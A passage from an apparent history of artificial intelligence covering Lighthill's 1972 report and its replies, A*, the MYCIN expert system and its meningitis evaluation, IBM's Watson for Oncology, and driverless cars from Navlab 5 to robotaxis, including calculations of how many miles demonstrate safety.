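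This growth, called the *combinatorial explosion*, affects knowledge as well as actions. If a program has 20 facts and may need to combine any three of them to draw a conclusion, it has 1,140 combinations to consider; with 2,000 facts, it has about 1.3 billion. Adding facts can therefore make a program worse at answering a question it could answer before. Minsky and Papert had seen this in programs that prove theorems. The programs did a "presentable job" with a small enough set of facts, but slowed to a stop as researchers relaxed the restrictions.

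The usual remedy is a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb for choosing which options the program tries. If a heuristic leaves 2 choices out of 10 at each step, a fifteen-step problem has only 32,768 sequences. SHRDLU's rule that it should clear a block before grasping it kept the program from trying movements that would not have helped. But Winograd had written that rule for blocks, and somebody would have to write new rules for every other subject.

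### Lighthill's report

In 1972 the Science Research Council, Britain's main funder of university science, asked James Lighthill to review AI. Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid dynamics, had no background in AI. He spent two months reading and corresponding with researchers. Lighthill (1972) called the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence*, a "highly personal view". The council published it with replies in 1973.

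Lighthill divided the field into three categories by purpose. Some researchers wanted to automate practical tasks, such as reading printed characters or assembling products. Others used computers to model the brain and nervous system. He thought both groups had made respectable progress, though less than they had hoped. He called the third category building robots and considered it a "bridge" between the other two. It included SHRDLU and chess programs as well as machines with arms, and was meant to supply ideas to the other two groups by mimicking human abilities in small domains. He found the results in this category much more disappointing than those in the other two.

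Lighthill wrote that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". He singled out one general cause, researchers' failure to recognise what the combinatorial explosion implied. He argued that programs succeeded only when they were given a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem. His best example was DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of a chemical from the output of a mass spectrometer. General-purpose programs, he said, had always disappointed on actual problems. On machine translation he relied on ALPAC's 1966 review and said that nothing since had shaken its conclusion.

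Lighthill also compared AI with ordinary engineering. A British company had used conventional control methods to build an automatic landing system for large aircraft, and the regulator had certified it after requiring a failure rate below one in ten million. By comparison, after some twenty-five years of work, chess programs played at the level of good members of an English county club.

SHRDLU was the obvious counterexample, because it had revived many researchers' optimism, and Lighthill discussed it in a separate postscript. He called Winograd's thesis on the program a pleasure to read and thought it had changed the study of language for the better. But SHRDLU needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a subject so limited that the program could resolve ambiguities by formal proof. Lighthill wrote that any attempt to extend its methods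 to a much wider subject would be "opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion".

Lighthill offered no calculation for this, and his argument is incomplete, because a wider subject also brings words with more meanings and facts that nobody has written down, which would cause trouble even for a computer with unlimited speed. Other parts of the report are weaker. Lighthill passed on a theory, which he called highly uncertain, that men build robots to make up for being unable to give birth. But his main observation was sound. The programs that worked were the ones whose authors had narrowed the problem and supplied the knowledge, and he had no evidence that anyone could do without either.

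### The replies

John McCarthy, who had named the field and ran the AI laboratory at Stanford, objected in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill's categories left no room for AI's main scientific purpose. He saw that purpose as studying the structure of information and of problem solving, whether the solver is a person, an animal or a machine. Playing chess, he wrote, seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". On this view, SHRDLU was worth building even if it had no practical use, as fruit flies are worth studying in genetics.

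McCarthy also denied that the combinatorial explosion had surprised anyone. He wrote that researchers had recognised it from the beginning and that a heuristic was by definition a device for reducing it. He granted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general theorem-proving methods. He and Lighthill disagreed more about whether this history counted against the field than about what had happened.

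McCarthy answered that the landing system worked because radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position relative to a straight runway, and somebody guaranteed that the runway was clear. A machine would need AI to land without radio aids on a dirt strip with cows and potholes. Driving a car in an uncontrolled environment would be harder still, and he said that AI methods were not nearly ready for it. So the landing system, like SHRDLU, relied on a simplified world. It worked in practice because airports kept real runways in the condition it required, which nobody was going to do for SHRDLU in the world at large.

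After defending the field, McCarthy criticised it. He said much of its work suffered from the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something no computer has done before and publishes a paper that reports the feat without explaining the mechanism. He also asked the inventors of general problem-solving schemes to express their hopes more cautiously, since some had published forecasts with specific dates and missed them.

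Four British researchers replied in the same volume. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, suggested that the middle category should stand for basic research with aims of its own. Christopher Longuet-Higgins thought AI was valuable chiefly for what it could contribute to the study of the mind, which he called "cognitive science". Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, sympathized more with Lighthill and thought the label "artificial intelligence" did more harm than good.

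Donald Michie had the most to lose, because his group at Edinburgh was building the kind of robot that Lighthill thought unpromising. He defended the work in print and in a televised debate at the Royal Institution in 1973, where McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory also argued against Lighthill. Michie argued that a general-purpose robot could learn new jobs without being redesigned for each one. His group's second robot, Freddy II, could pick wooden parts out of a heap and assemble them into a toy car. Unlike SHRDLU, it handled real objects, but its builders had chosen the parts and shown them to it beforehand.

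Both sides made forecasts that failed. Lighthill thought handwriting recognition was "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read the amounts on millions of cheques a day. McCarthy had bet £250 that chess programs would do much better by 1978, and lost. He also expected that programs would have to recognise the patterns human players see in order to play at master level, but Belle, a chess computer from Bell Laboratories, reached that level in 1983 mainly by searching very fast. Chess has fixed rules and a small board, so enough speed and good pruning could eventually overcome the combinatorial explosion. Lighthill was right in his most important forecast, that nobody would build a general system that could learn and organise a large body of knowledge before the end of the century.

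### The effect in Britain

Histories of AI often say that the report led the British government to end support for AI in most universities. Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, an archive page, gives a milder account. It describes a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and at the research council, which lasted almost a decade, but adds that AI research continued. Work on Freddy II went on until 1976. Lighthill made no costed recommendations, and the published version left out his comments on particular British projects, so the damage came largely from how others used his judgement.

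There were also local reasons for the review. Edinburgh was pressing the council to buy it an expensive American computer, and members of its AI department were quarrelling with each other. The next large British programme began only after a meeting in September 1982 on "intelligent knowledge-based systems". As the name suggests, the field had by then largely accepted Lighthill's point that programs needed detailed knowledge of a particular subject.

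### Could anyone join the micro-worlds together?

The MIT group also wanted to get beyond blocks. In a 1973 proposal to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the American military agency that paid for much of the group's work, Minsky wrote that AI was on the threshold of programs that could react reasonably to quite complicated situations. He proposed to move on to electronic circuits, which a program would diagnose and a small robotic system would repair. According to a later proposal, which Winston published in 1976, Winograd's program had astonished everyone, but extending this kind of ability to larger worlds had not proved straightforward.

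Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, thought the strategy itself was the problem. In the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, he argued that micro-worlds are not small pieces of the everyday world. A physicist can often study parts of a system separately and then combine the results, but Dreyfus thought nobody could understand the worlds of business and theatre separately and then assemble ordinary life from them. Someone who understands business already understands what it is to want something, to own it and to make a promise. In his view, each special world is a variation on a shared background that it presupposes, so a programmer who isolates one of these worlds leaves out what gives it meaning.

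Winograd told SHRDLU which blocks he owned, and it answered questions about them correctly. But the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon pointed out that in SHRDLU, owning a block meant only that the block had a label. The program had no way to connect the label with buying, giving or asking permission, and adding more blocks would not have provided one.

Minsky and Papert would have accepted much of this. They had listed "owning" among the things that any six-year-old understands much better than any program. But they disputed that the gap was permanent. They thought researchers could describe the missing knowledge too, given enough models and a way to organise them. Dreyfus replied that the background consists largely of skills and habits, which people do not hold as descriptions.

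Papert had already attacked Dreyfus's reasoning in a 1968 memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. He was answering a 1965 paper by Dreyfus and an article from 1967, and he mocked the suggestion that an arm controlled by a digital computer could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. In the 1980s, Russell Andersson of Bell Laboratories built one that could. Papert had found a real weakness, because Dreyfus tended to treat what engineers had not yet done as something computers could not do, the same mistake Bar-Hillel had made about translation. But the memo appeared before SHRDLU was finished and does not cover the later argument about micro-worlds.

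Dreyfus's position on that narrower question has held up well. Nobody ever joined a set of micro-worlds into a general understanding of everyday life. The systems that now handle ordinary conversation learned from enormous quantities of text on every subject at once. These systems run on digital computers, so their success does not support his wider doubts about such machines.

### What survived

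Shakey never left its rooms, but some of the methods its builders invented are still in use. The best known is A* (pronounced "A star"), a way of finding the shortest route, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. For each place $n$ that the search has reached, A* calculates

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the distance travelled so far and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance left. It always continues from the place with the lowest total. Suppose one junction is 4 km from the start and 10 km from the goal in a straight line, and another is 7 km from the start and 5 km from the goal. Their totals are 14 and 12, so A* explores the second junction first, although it is further from the start. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete route that A* selects is guaranteed to be a shortest one.

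Lighthill had objected that programs of this kind need a person to estimate how near each point is to the goal. For a route on a map, the straight-line distance can serve as the estimate, because no road is shorter. A* does not eliminate the combinatorial explosion, and it can still be impractically slow without a good estimate. But it came with a proof of what it would do and under what condition, so a programmer with a new problem could check the condition before relying on the result. Route planners and video games have used A* and its descendants ever since.

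## Medical advice systems: MYCIN and Watson for Oncology

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN to advise doctors on drugs for serious infections. It was an *expert system*, a program that applies specialists' knowledge in the form of rules. Lighthill's best example of a successful program had been DENDRAL, another Stanford project, which relied on detailed knowledge of chemistry. MYCIN's builders wanted to find out whether a program using rules alone could match a medical expert.

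Doctors often have to start treating an infection before the laboratory has identified the organism. They have to choose drugs that will work against every likely cause without giving the patient more than necessary. MYCIN first covered blood infections and later meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord.

### How MYCIN reasoned

Edward Shortliffe began MYCIN as a doctoral student, working with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects the results of almost ten years' work. Its concluding chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, gives MYCIN's size as 450 rules and about 1,000 further facts, with a list of 120 organisms.

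Under one rule, if an organism was gram-positive (it kept a purple dye in a standard laboratory test), was round and grew in chains, there was suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that it was a streptococcus. The program worked backwards from such conclusions. To decide whether an organism was a streptococcus, it found the rules that could establish this and checked their conditions, asking the doctor about any condition that no rule could settle. A doctor who typed "WHY" saw the rule that had prompted the question, and could type it again to see the next rule in the chain, much as SHRDLU gave one goal after another when Winograd kept asking why.

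The 0.7 is a *certainty factor*, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) that a specialist estimated for each rule. A rule's conclusion could be no more certain than its weakest condition allowed:

$$CF(\text{conclusion}) = CF(\text{rule}) \times \min(CF(\text{conditions})).$$

Suppose the doctor is sure about the dye test and the round shape but gives the chains a certainty of only 0.8. The rule then supports streptococcus with a strength of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Now suppose a second rule, based on where the infection is, supports it with a strength of 0.4. For two pieces of supporting evidence $x$ and $y$, MYCIN used

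$$CF(x, y) = x + y\,(1 - x),$$

which gives 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.736. The second rule closes 40% of the gap that the first one left. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never exceeds 1.

This formula can count the same evidence twice. If two findings nearly always occur together, the second adds almost no information, but the total still rises. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976), J. Barclay Adams showed that much of the scheme was equivalent to ordinary probability theory with the assumption that the pieces of evidence were independent. Shortliffe later co-wrote *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which recommends a method with a firmer basis in probability. But MYCIN did not need very precise numbers, because it used them to pick out a group of likely organisms rather than a single one. It then looked for drugs that would cover the group,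 considering the patient's allergies, age and kidney function.

### Ten cases of meningitis

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked or what information it held about meningitis chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. The team summarized each case in detail and gave the summaries to MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, two less senior doctors and a medical student. The doctors and the student could consult any book and take as long as they liked.

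Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the recommendations, along with the treatment each patient had received. They did not know who had prescribed what, or that one prescriber was a computer program. For each case, the judges chose their own treatment, then rated each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. With ten cases and eight judges, each prescriber received 80 ratings.

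| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable or equivalent | Cases acceptable to most judges | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5–62.5% | 3–5 | 0–1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest score, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. Such a small margin over ten cases supports the claim that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists, but not that it was better. It also recommended drugs sparingly. In eight cases the patients' own doctors had prescribed two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

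MYCIN's score of 65% can be interpreted only by comparing it with the specialists' scores. It may look poor for a program at expert level, but the specialists disagreed with each other just as much. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin. Four judges had chosen the same drug, but the other four rated the choice unacceptable because they wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism.

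This was a good test of MYCIN's judgement, but it was still a laboratory result, because somebody had already gathered each patient's history, examination and test results into a summary. Yu and colleagues wrote that they had not settled whether practising doctors would accept the program, whether it would improve patients' care, what it would cost or what its legal implications were.

### Why doctors never used it

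MYCIN's builders had meant to test it on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped developing it in 1978. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of their book, Buchanan and Shortliffe write that MYCIN worked well enough for a clinical test, but they knew doctors would probably reject it "for mundane reasons".

To use MYCIN, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other computers at Stanford, but the team lacked the resources to connect the machines, which it had considered doing. MYCIN also ran on a shared research computer that was too unreliable for a hospital service. A consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour when that computer was busy, and a doctor had the option of phoning a specialist instead.

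The typing was made worse by a design in which MYCIN controlled the conversation. Its builders chose this so that the program would not have to interpret free English, but a doctor who knew the crucial fact could not offer it until MYCIN asked the right question. The program also depended on its users to give sensible answers. John McCarthy, Lighthill's old opponent, once entered that a sample from a male patient had come from amniotic fluid, the liquid around a fetus, and MYCIN accepted this.

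Most doctors were also satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. The builders had found considerable evidence that doctors often chose badly, but a particular doctor won't ask for help just because doctors in general need it. Doctors at a teaching hospital like Stanford's perhaps needed help least, and the team had little daily contact with doctors elsewhere who might have needed it more.

Buchanan and Shortliffe, who helped build MYCIN, give much more weight to the time a consultation took than to legal liability, which popular accounts often blame for the system's failure to enter clinical use. They mention liability mainly as a reason why a program must explain itself, since a doctor who prescribes a drug without understanding the alternatives may be negligent. MYCIN could display its rules, but doctors could find them hard to follow out of context.

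Keeping the rules current would also have taken continuing work. Within five years of the project's end, new antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections, and nobody had added them to MYCIN. Two of its medical experts were leaving Stanford, and money for further medical work was hard to find. The computer scientists admitted that they had lost interest in hospital trials and preferred to work on the program's scientific shortcomings.

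*Major Lessons from This Work* calls the project's original belief the "better mousetrap" theory, the idea that if you build a program that solves an important problem well, the world will adopt it. Buchanan and Shortliffe came to think this naive. For their next program, ONCOCIN, they studied the cancer clinic before designing anything. Doctors there already filled in a paper form for each patient on chemotherapy, so the team put the form on a screen. Completing it took five to seven minutes, and the program worked out a treatment plan while the doctor entered the data. Stanford's clinic began limited use in May 1981. ONCOCIN's knowledge was also easier to obtain, because the clinic's treatment plans were already written down, so better design may not be the only reason the program came into use.

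MYCIN influenced other programs even though doctors did not use it. The team removed the medical rules and released the rest as EMYCIN, a tool for building expert systems on other subjects. Wyatt, a researcher at University College London, credits the project with encouraging widespread experiments and a thriving commercial sector in the 1980s. Some rule-based systems of that period entered routine use, including XCON, which configured computer orders.

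### From a quiz to cancer care

In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat two former champions on *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz in which contestants race to buzz in and give a short answer to a clue. Watson searched a large store of text for candidate answers, scored the evidence for each and buzzed only when its confidence was high enough. The quiz therefore tested how quickly it could find facts and how well it could determine when not to answer. IBM could train and test Watson on thousands of old clues with known answers.

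Mistakes also did little harm. In the final round of one game, where contestants have to answer, Watson named Toronto as a US city. It lost the $947 it had bet but still won the match.

Cancer doctors, unlike quiz contestants, must first work out the patient's condition from notes, scans and test results. There may then be several reasonable treatments or no good one, and the right choice can depend on the patient's wishes, other illnesses and insurance. Nobody can check afterwards whether another choice would have been better, because each patient receives only one course of treatment. A system that excels at finding facts in published text might help with some of this, but the quiz provided no evidence about whether it could do the rest.

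One of IBM's first medical partners was the University of Texas's MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. Their Oncology Expert Advisor was meant to use lung cancer and leukaemia patients' records to recommend treatments and match patients with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). MD Anderson shelved it in late 2016. A university audit found that the hospital had spent $62.1 million and skirted procurement rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). The audit examined purchasing, so it does not show whether the system's advice was good.

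Lynda Chin, who led the project, described its technical problems in *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* (Ross and Swetlitz, 2017), an investigation for the health news site STAT. Medical records were full of abbreviations, mistakes and personal styles, and she said teaching a machine to read one was "a lot harder than anyone thought". She also wanted Watson to find new patterns in how patients respond to treatment. Even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few once her team divided them into groups, and no network of hospitals was supplying more. IBM replied that her project was separate from Watson for Oncology, the product it sold to hospitals.

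### Training Watson for Oncology

Ross and Swetlitz found that Watson for Oncology's recommendations came entirely from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The doctors decided which facts about a patient mattered and which treatments the system should show in green (recommended), orange (an alternative) or red (not recommended). The system worked less like the Watson that played *Jeopardy!* than its name suggests. Its most similar task was searching the medical literature, but it did this only to find articles to display beside a recommendation the doctors had already determined.

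Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, said that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. The supporting study it displayed was of patients whose cancer had spread there. Watson could not show him why it had chosen the drug, whereas MYCIN could have displayed a rule behind its recommendation.

Ross and Swetlitz watched one training session, on bladder cancer, in which doctors had to decide what Watson should recommend when the disease had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. There was little evidence for any option, but the doctors had to assign each one a colour. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, defended using his hospital's judgement in such cases. He called it "a very unapologetic bias", based on long experience, and wanted patients elsewhere to benefit from it.

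Watson was as laborious to maintain as MYCIN. After nearly six years, it had been trained in seven types of cancer. Mark Kris, another lead trainer, said that the treatment of metastatic lung cancer had recently changed worldwide within a week, and the system could not change that fast. Hospitals that did not pay to link Watson to their records also had to type in each patient's details. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, this took a nurse about 90 minutes a week.

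In July 2018, STAT reported on internal slides from a year earlier in which an IBM executive, Andrew Norden, described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example, which Gizmodo recounts, Watson suggested a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning about fatal bleeding. According to the slides, the problem was that Watson had been trained on hypothetical patients instead of real ones. A doctor at Jupiter had complained to IBM that "we bought it for marketing", according to The Daily Beast.

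IBM said the report was not "an accurate or timely representation", and Fortune (2018) noted that no patients had been harmed. IBM had said that Watson's advice was based on real patients' data. STAT's 2017 account partly supports this, because the bladder cancer team planned to use real cases from Sloan Kettering in later sessions. But those cases would have taught Watson which treatments the hospital's doctors preferred rather than which patients lived longer.

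IBM agreed in January 2022 to sell much of Watson Health's data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm, which renamed it Merative. Watson Health was a large division with many products, so the sale is weaker evidence against Watson for Oncology than the reports from hospitals are.

### Agreement with experts

Most of the research on Watson for Oncology consisted of *concordance* studies, which counted how often its recommendation for a patient matched that of the local doctors or of a tumour board, a group of specialists who discuss difficult cases. Ross and Swetlitz reported agreement of about 33% at a Danish hospital, which decided not to buy the system, and up to 96% for some cancers elsewhere. At that time the studies were only conference abstracts, and all but one involved IBM staff, a paying customer or both.

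Much of the variation was related to geography. The Danish doctors thought Watson relied too heavily on American studies. A hospital in Taiwan expected it to be useful because doctors there followed American guidelines, although they often gave lower doses. In South Korea, the national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson recommended most often for breast cancer. So a concordance figure partly measures how closely local practice resembles Sloan Kettering's.

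Agreement also depends on how researchers count it. In 2018, S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues at Manipal Hospitals in India reported in *Annals of Oncology* that Watson agreed with their tumour board on 93% of 638 breast cancers. They counted a match if the board's choice was among Watson's recommended treatments or its alternatives. Some of the board's decisions were up to two years old and treatments had changed, so the board reviewed the cases where the two had first disagreed, without knowing which recommendation was whose. That second review was reasonable, but 93% is not how often Watson's first choice matched the board's original decision.

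Even perfect agreement would not show that patients benefit. If a doctor has already chosen a treatment and Watson recommends the same one, the patient receives what he or she would have received anyway. Treatment can improve only where the two disagree and the doctor changes course. Let $a$ be the rate of agreement, $s$ the share of disagreements in which the doctor switches to the system's choice, and $\Delta$ the average change in the chance of a good outcome when this happens. The average effect per patient is

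$$B = (1 - a)\, s\, \Delta .$$

If the system and the doctors agree in 96% of cases, the doctors switch in half of the rest, and each switch raises the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points, $B$ is 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.002, or two more good outcomes per 1,000 patients. With 33% agreement, it would be about 34 more per 1,000. But if the system's choices were 10 points worse than the doctors', $\Delta$ would be negative and there would be about 34 fewer good outcomes per 1,000. A concordance study measures $a$ but not $\Delta$, whose sign determines whether the system helps or harms patients.

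MYCIN's evaluation also relied on expert opinion and did not measure benefit to patients, but it was more informative. The judges rated human specialists alongside the program without knowing which was which, so readers could see how much disagreement to expect. Yu and colleagues also tested whether each treatment would have worked against the organism that the laboratory eventually found, a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion.

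Norden thought it unreasonable to demand a clinical trial before selling Watson. He told STAT that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes. The comparison does not fit, because almost everyone who jumps without a parachute dies, so the benefit of parachutes is obvious. Specialists were already treating cancer patients at most of these hospitals, and any extra benefit from Watson would have been small enough to need careful measurement.

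IBM's partners also claimed benefits that a concordance study cannot detect. Doctors in Taiwan said Watson saved them from searching the literature. At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, junior doctors could use its data to challenge their seniors, and patients took home a packet explaining their options. Somashekhar said that for every case his tumour board discussed, it had no time for five others. In *The Shaming of Watson*, Selanikio considered some of STAT's criticisms "frankly silly" and the results promising. These benefits are plausible, and researchers could have measured several of them, for example by timing doctors with and without the system. IBM said in 2017 that it was pursuing studies of the effect on doctors and patients, but had completed none.

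The best case for Watson came from a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists. Its doctors followed Watson's suggestions almost 100% of the time, according to a manager whose company was the hospital's majority owner. Copying Sloan Kettering could have improved care there, because the alternative was a generalist with little or no cancer training. But the figure reflects the doctors' trust in Watson and doesn't show how their patients fared. Their lack of specialist training would also have made them the least able to notice a dangerous recommendation.

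## Driverless cars from the 2007 Urban Challenge to robotaxis

Driving is easier to judge than cancer treatment, because police, insurers and regulators count crashes. Cars have steered themselves over long distances since 1995, but no company offered the general public taxi rides with nobody at the wheel until 2020.

### 98% of the way to San Diego

In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in Navlab 5, a minivan that steered itself for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%. Jochem recalls the trip in Crowe (2015), *Back to the Future*. The team built the system for under $20,000 and sold T-shirts to help pay for food and hotels. A camera below the rear-view mirror filmed the road, and a program called RALPH found lane markings, oil spots or ruts in snow and steered along them.

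Carnegie Mellon University's *Navlab 5* mentions in passing that the researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, so the 98.2% covers only steering, mostly on long-distance highways. Later that year, a German car, VaMP, drove more than 1,600 km and also controlled its speed, according to Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*.

Twenty years later, the parts supplier Delphi sent a car from San Francisco to New York. It drove itself for 99% of the 3,400 miles, as Durbin (2015) reported in *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip*. The rise from 98.2% to 99% understates the progress, because Delphi's car handled more of the driving tasks. But people still had to drive the remaining 1%, about 34 miles, which included construction zones and other tricky places. Treating either percentage as the share of the problem solved is an example of Bar-Hillel's 80% fallacy.

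### The Urban Challenge

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held its first race for driverless vehicles in the desert in March 2004. The best vehicle covered 7.4 miles of a 142-mile course. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a second desert race. DARPA then moved the competition to streets with traffic, holding the Urban Challenge on 3 November 2007 at a former air force base in Victorville, California.

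SPIE's *DARPA challenge video* describes the course as running through a deserted residential neighbourhood. The course was closed to the public, and DARPA had laid more than four miles of protective barriers for the test courses. Of the 89 teams that applied, 11 reached the final. The finalists received a map of the roads two days ahead and a list of checkpoints five minutes before the start. Their vehicles had to obey California's driving rules at up to 30 mph while sharing the roads with each other and with thirty cars fitted with safety cages and driven by professionals. A chase car with an emergency stop control followed each robot.

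By mid-morning, officials had removed almost half the vehicles from the Urban Challenge. They stopped one truck moments before it would have driven into a building. Later, MIT's car came up behind Cornell's, which had stopped in the road. According to MIT Technology Review (2007), MIT's car treated Cornell's as a stationary object and pulled out to pass, but Cornell's car started moving again and hit MIT's. Neither car suffered much damage.

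Six vehicles finished, three of them with some human help. Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe from Carnegie Mellon and its industrial partners, won with a time 19 minutes better than Stanford's.

MIT News described the Urban Challenge course as "the equivalent of downtown traffic". But Urmson, Baker and colleagues (2009), from the winning team, pointed out in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* that the course had no pedestrians, traffic lights, adversarial drivers or bumper-to-bumper traffic. They also wrote that nobody yet had adequate methods for showing that such a complicated vehicle would behave as intended. Still, they concluded that the question was no longer whether vehicles would become autonomous but "when and where can I get one?"

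Boss needed its error-recovery program 17 times during the final. Twice it made a U-turn because it detected traffic blocking its lane when there was none, which added two unnecessary miles in total. The recovery program tried a series of increasingly risky manoeuvres. If Boss had moved less than a metre in five minutes, it would make a small random movement to free itself or get a better view. This was a sensible way to finish a race on a closed course, but on a public street, a car that keeps trying riskier movements when it can't proceed may hit somebody.

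### Forecasts from 2012 to 2019

Robots had gone from 7 miles of desert to more than 50 miles of traffic in under four years, so it was not absurd to expect products soon. Google started its driverless-car project in 2009, hired Chris Urmson, who had led Boss's technical development, and had driven more than 700,000 miles on public roads by about 2014. Some forecasts had dates:

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
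|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Partly right: a small group of volunteers began riding in Phoenix in 2017, with safety drivers |
| August 2013 | Nissan | Several affordable self-driving models on sale by 2020 | Nissan sold only driver assistance |
| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, Google | His team aims to make sure his 11-year-old son won't need a driving licence in four and a half years | Missed |
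| July 2015 | Dean Pomerleau | Commercial autonomous vehicles "five or 10 years" away | Right, if robotaxis count |
| August 2016 | Ford | A ride service using cars with no steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint developer, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Robotaxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022, in part of San Francisco |
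| January 2018 | Rodney Brooks, roboticist | No driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up point in a major US city before 2032, even in a restricted area | Waymo came close to this in San Francisco by 2024 |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla's first service began in 2025, with an employee in each car |

Pomerleau had made an overly optimistic forecast before. He told Carnegie Mellon University (2015) that at the time of the Navlab trip, his team had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years. These forecasts are well known but not a representative sample. Most were too optimistic, although Brooks, a prominent sceptic, was too pessimistic.

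### Rare events and other people

Suppose a car meets a situation it cannot handle once in every 100,000 miles. An American who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet one about every eight years and might consider the car nearly perfect. A fleet of 3,000 taxis, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would meet 1,500 such situations a year. The developers may see few of them before launch. A million test miles would include only about ten, and those ten might all be different.

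*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) lists ordinary conditions that the cameras and software of the time handled poorly, such as lane markings partly under snow or a traffic sign behind a branch. Engineers usually responded by collecting more examples of each problem, but Cummings doubted that they could ever collect enough. People fill in what they can't see with what they expect to see, and she argued that machine learning fundamentally lacked this ability.

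The strong version of that argument has become hard to defend since driverless taxis began operating. The taxis still make the kind of mistakes she described, but developers reduced those mistakes enough to run a service without first giving cars a general ability to reason. Her warning that an impressive demonstration is no substitute for testing is easier to defend.

Other road users are harder to handle than snow because they react to the car. Cummings describes a driverless shuttle that stopped behind a lorry. The lorry driver reversed slowly to make room for a manoeuvre and expected the vehicle behind to back up too, as a human driver would have done. The shuttle had no rule for this and could not reverse, and the two collided. Even a perfect measurement of the lorry's position would not have helped the shuttle work out what the driver expected.

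### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to show that it was at least this safe.

Let $F$ be the chance of a death in any one mile, here $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$. The chance of getting through a mile without a death is $R = 1 - F$, and the chance of $n$ such miles in a row is $R^n$. If a fleet at the human rate would have no more than a 5% chance of so long a run without a death, a run of that length is evidence, at 95% confidence, that the fleet's rate is lower. Setting $R^n = 0.05$ gives

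$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln R} \approx \frac{-2.996}{-1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred driverless cars running day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, even if nobody died. To measure a death rate near the human one to within 20%, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles. Google's cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

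*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes such estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This objection doesn't apply to the 275 million figure, because Kalra and Paddock derived it from the binomial distribution. They used the normal approximation only for the larger estimate, where 96 deaths are enough for it to work well.

The formula has other limits. It treats all miles alike, though a mile of empty highway is a much easier test than a mile of city centre. It also assumes the car stays the same, but developers constantly change the software, and strictly speaking each change makes the earlier miles weaker evidence. However, injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so the same calculation for injuries requires only about 4 million miles.

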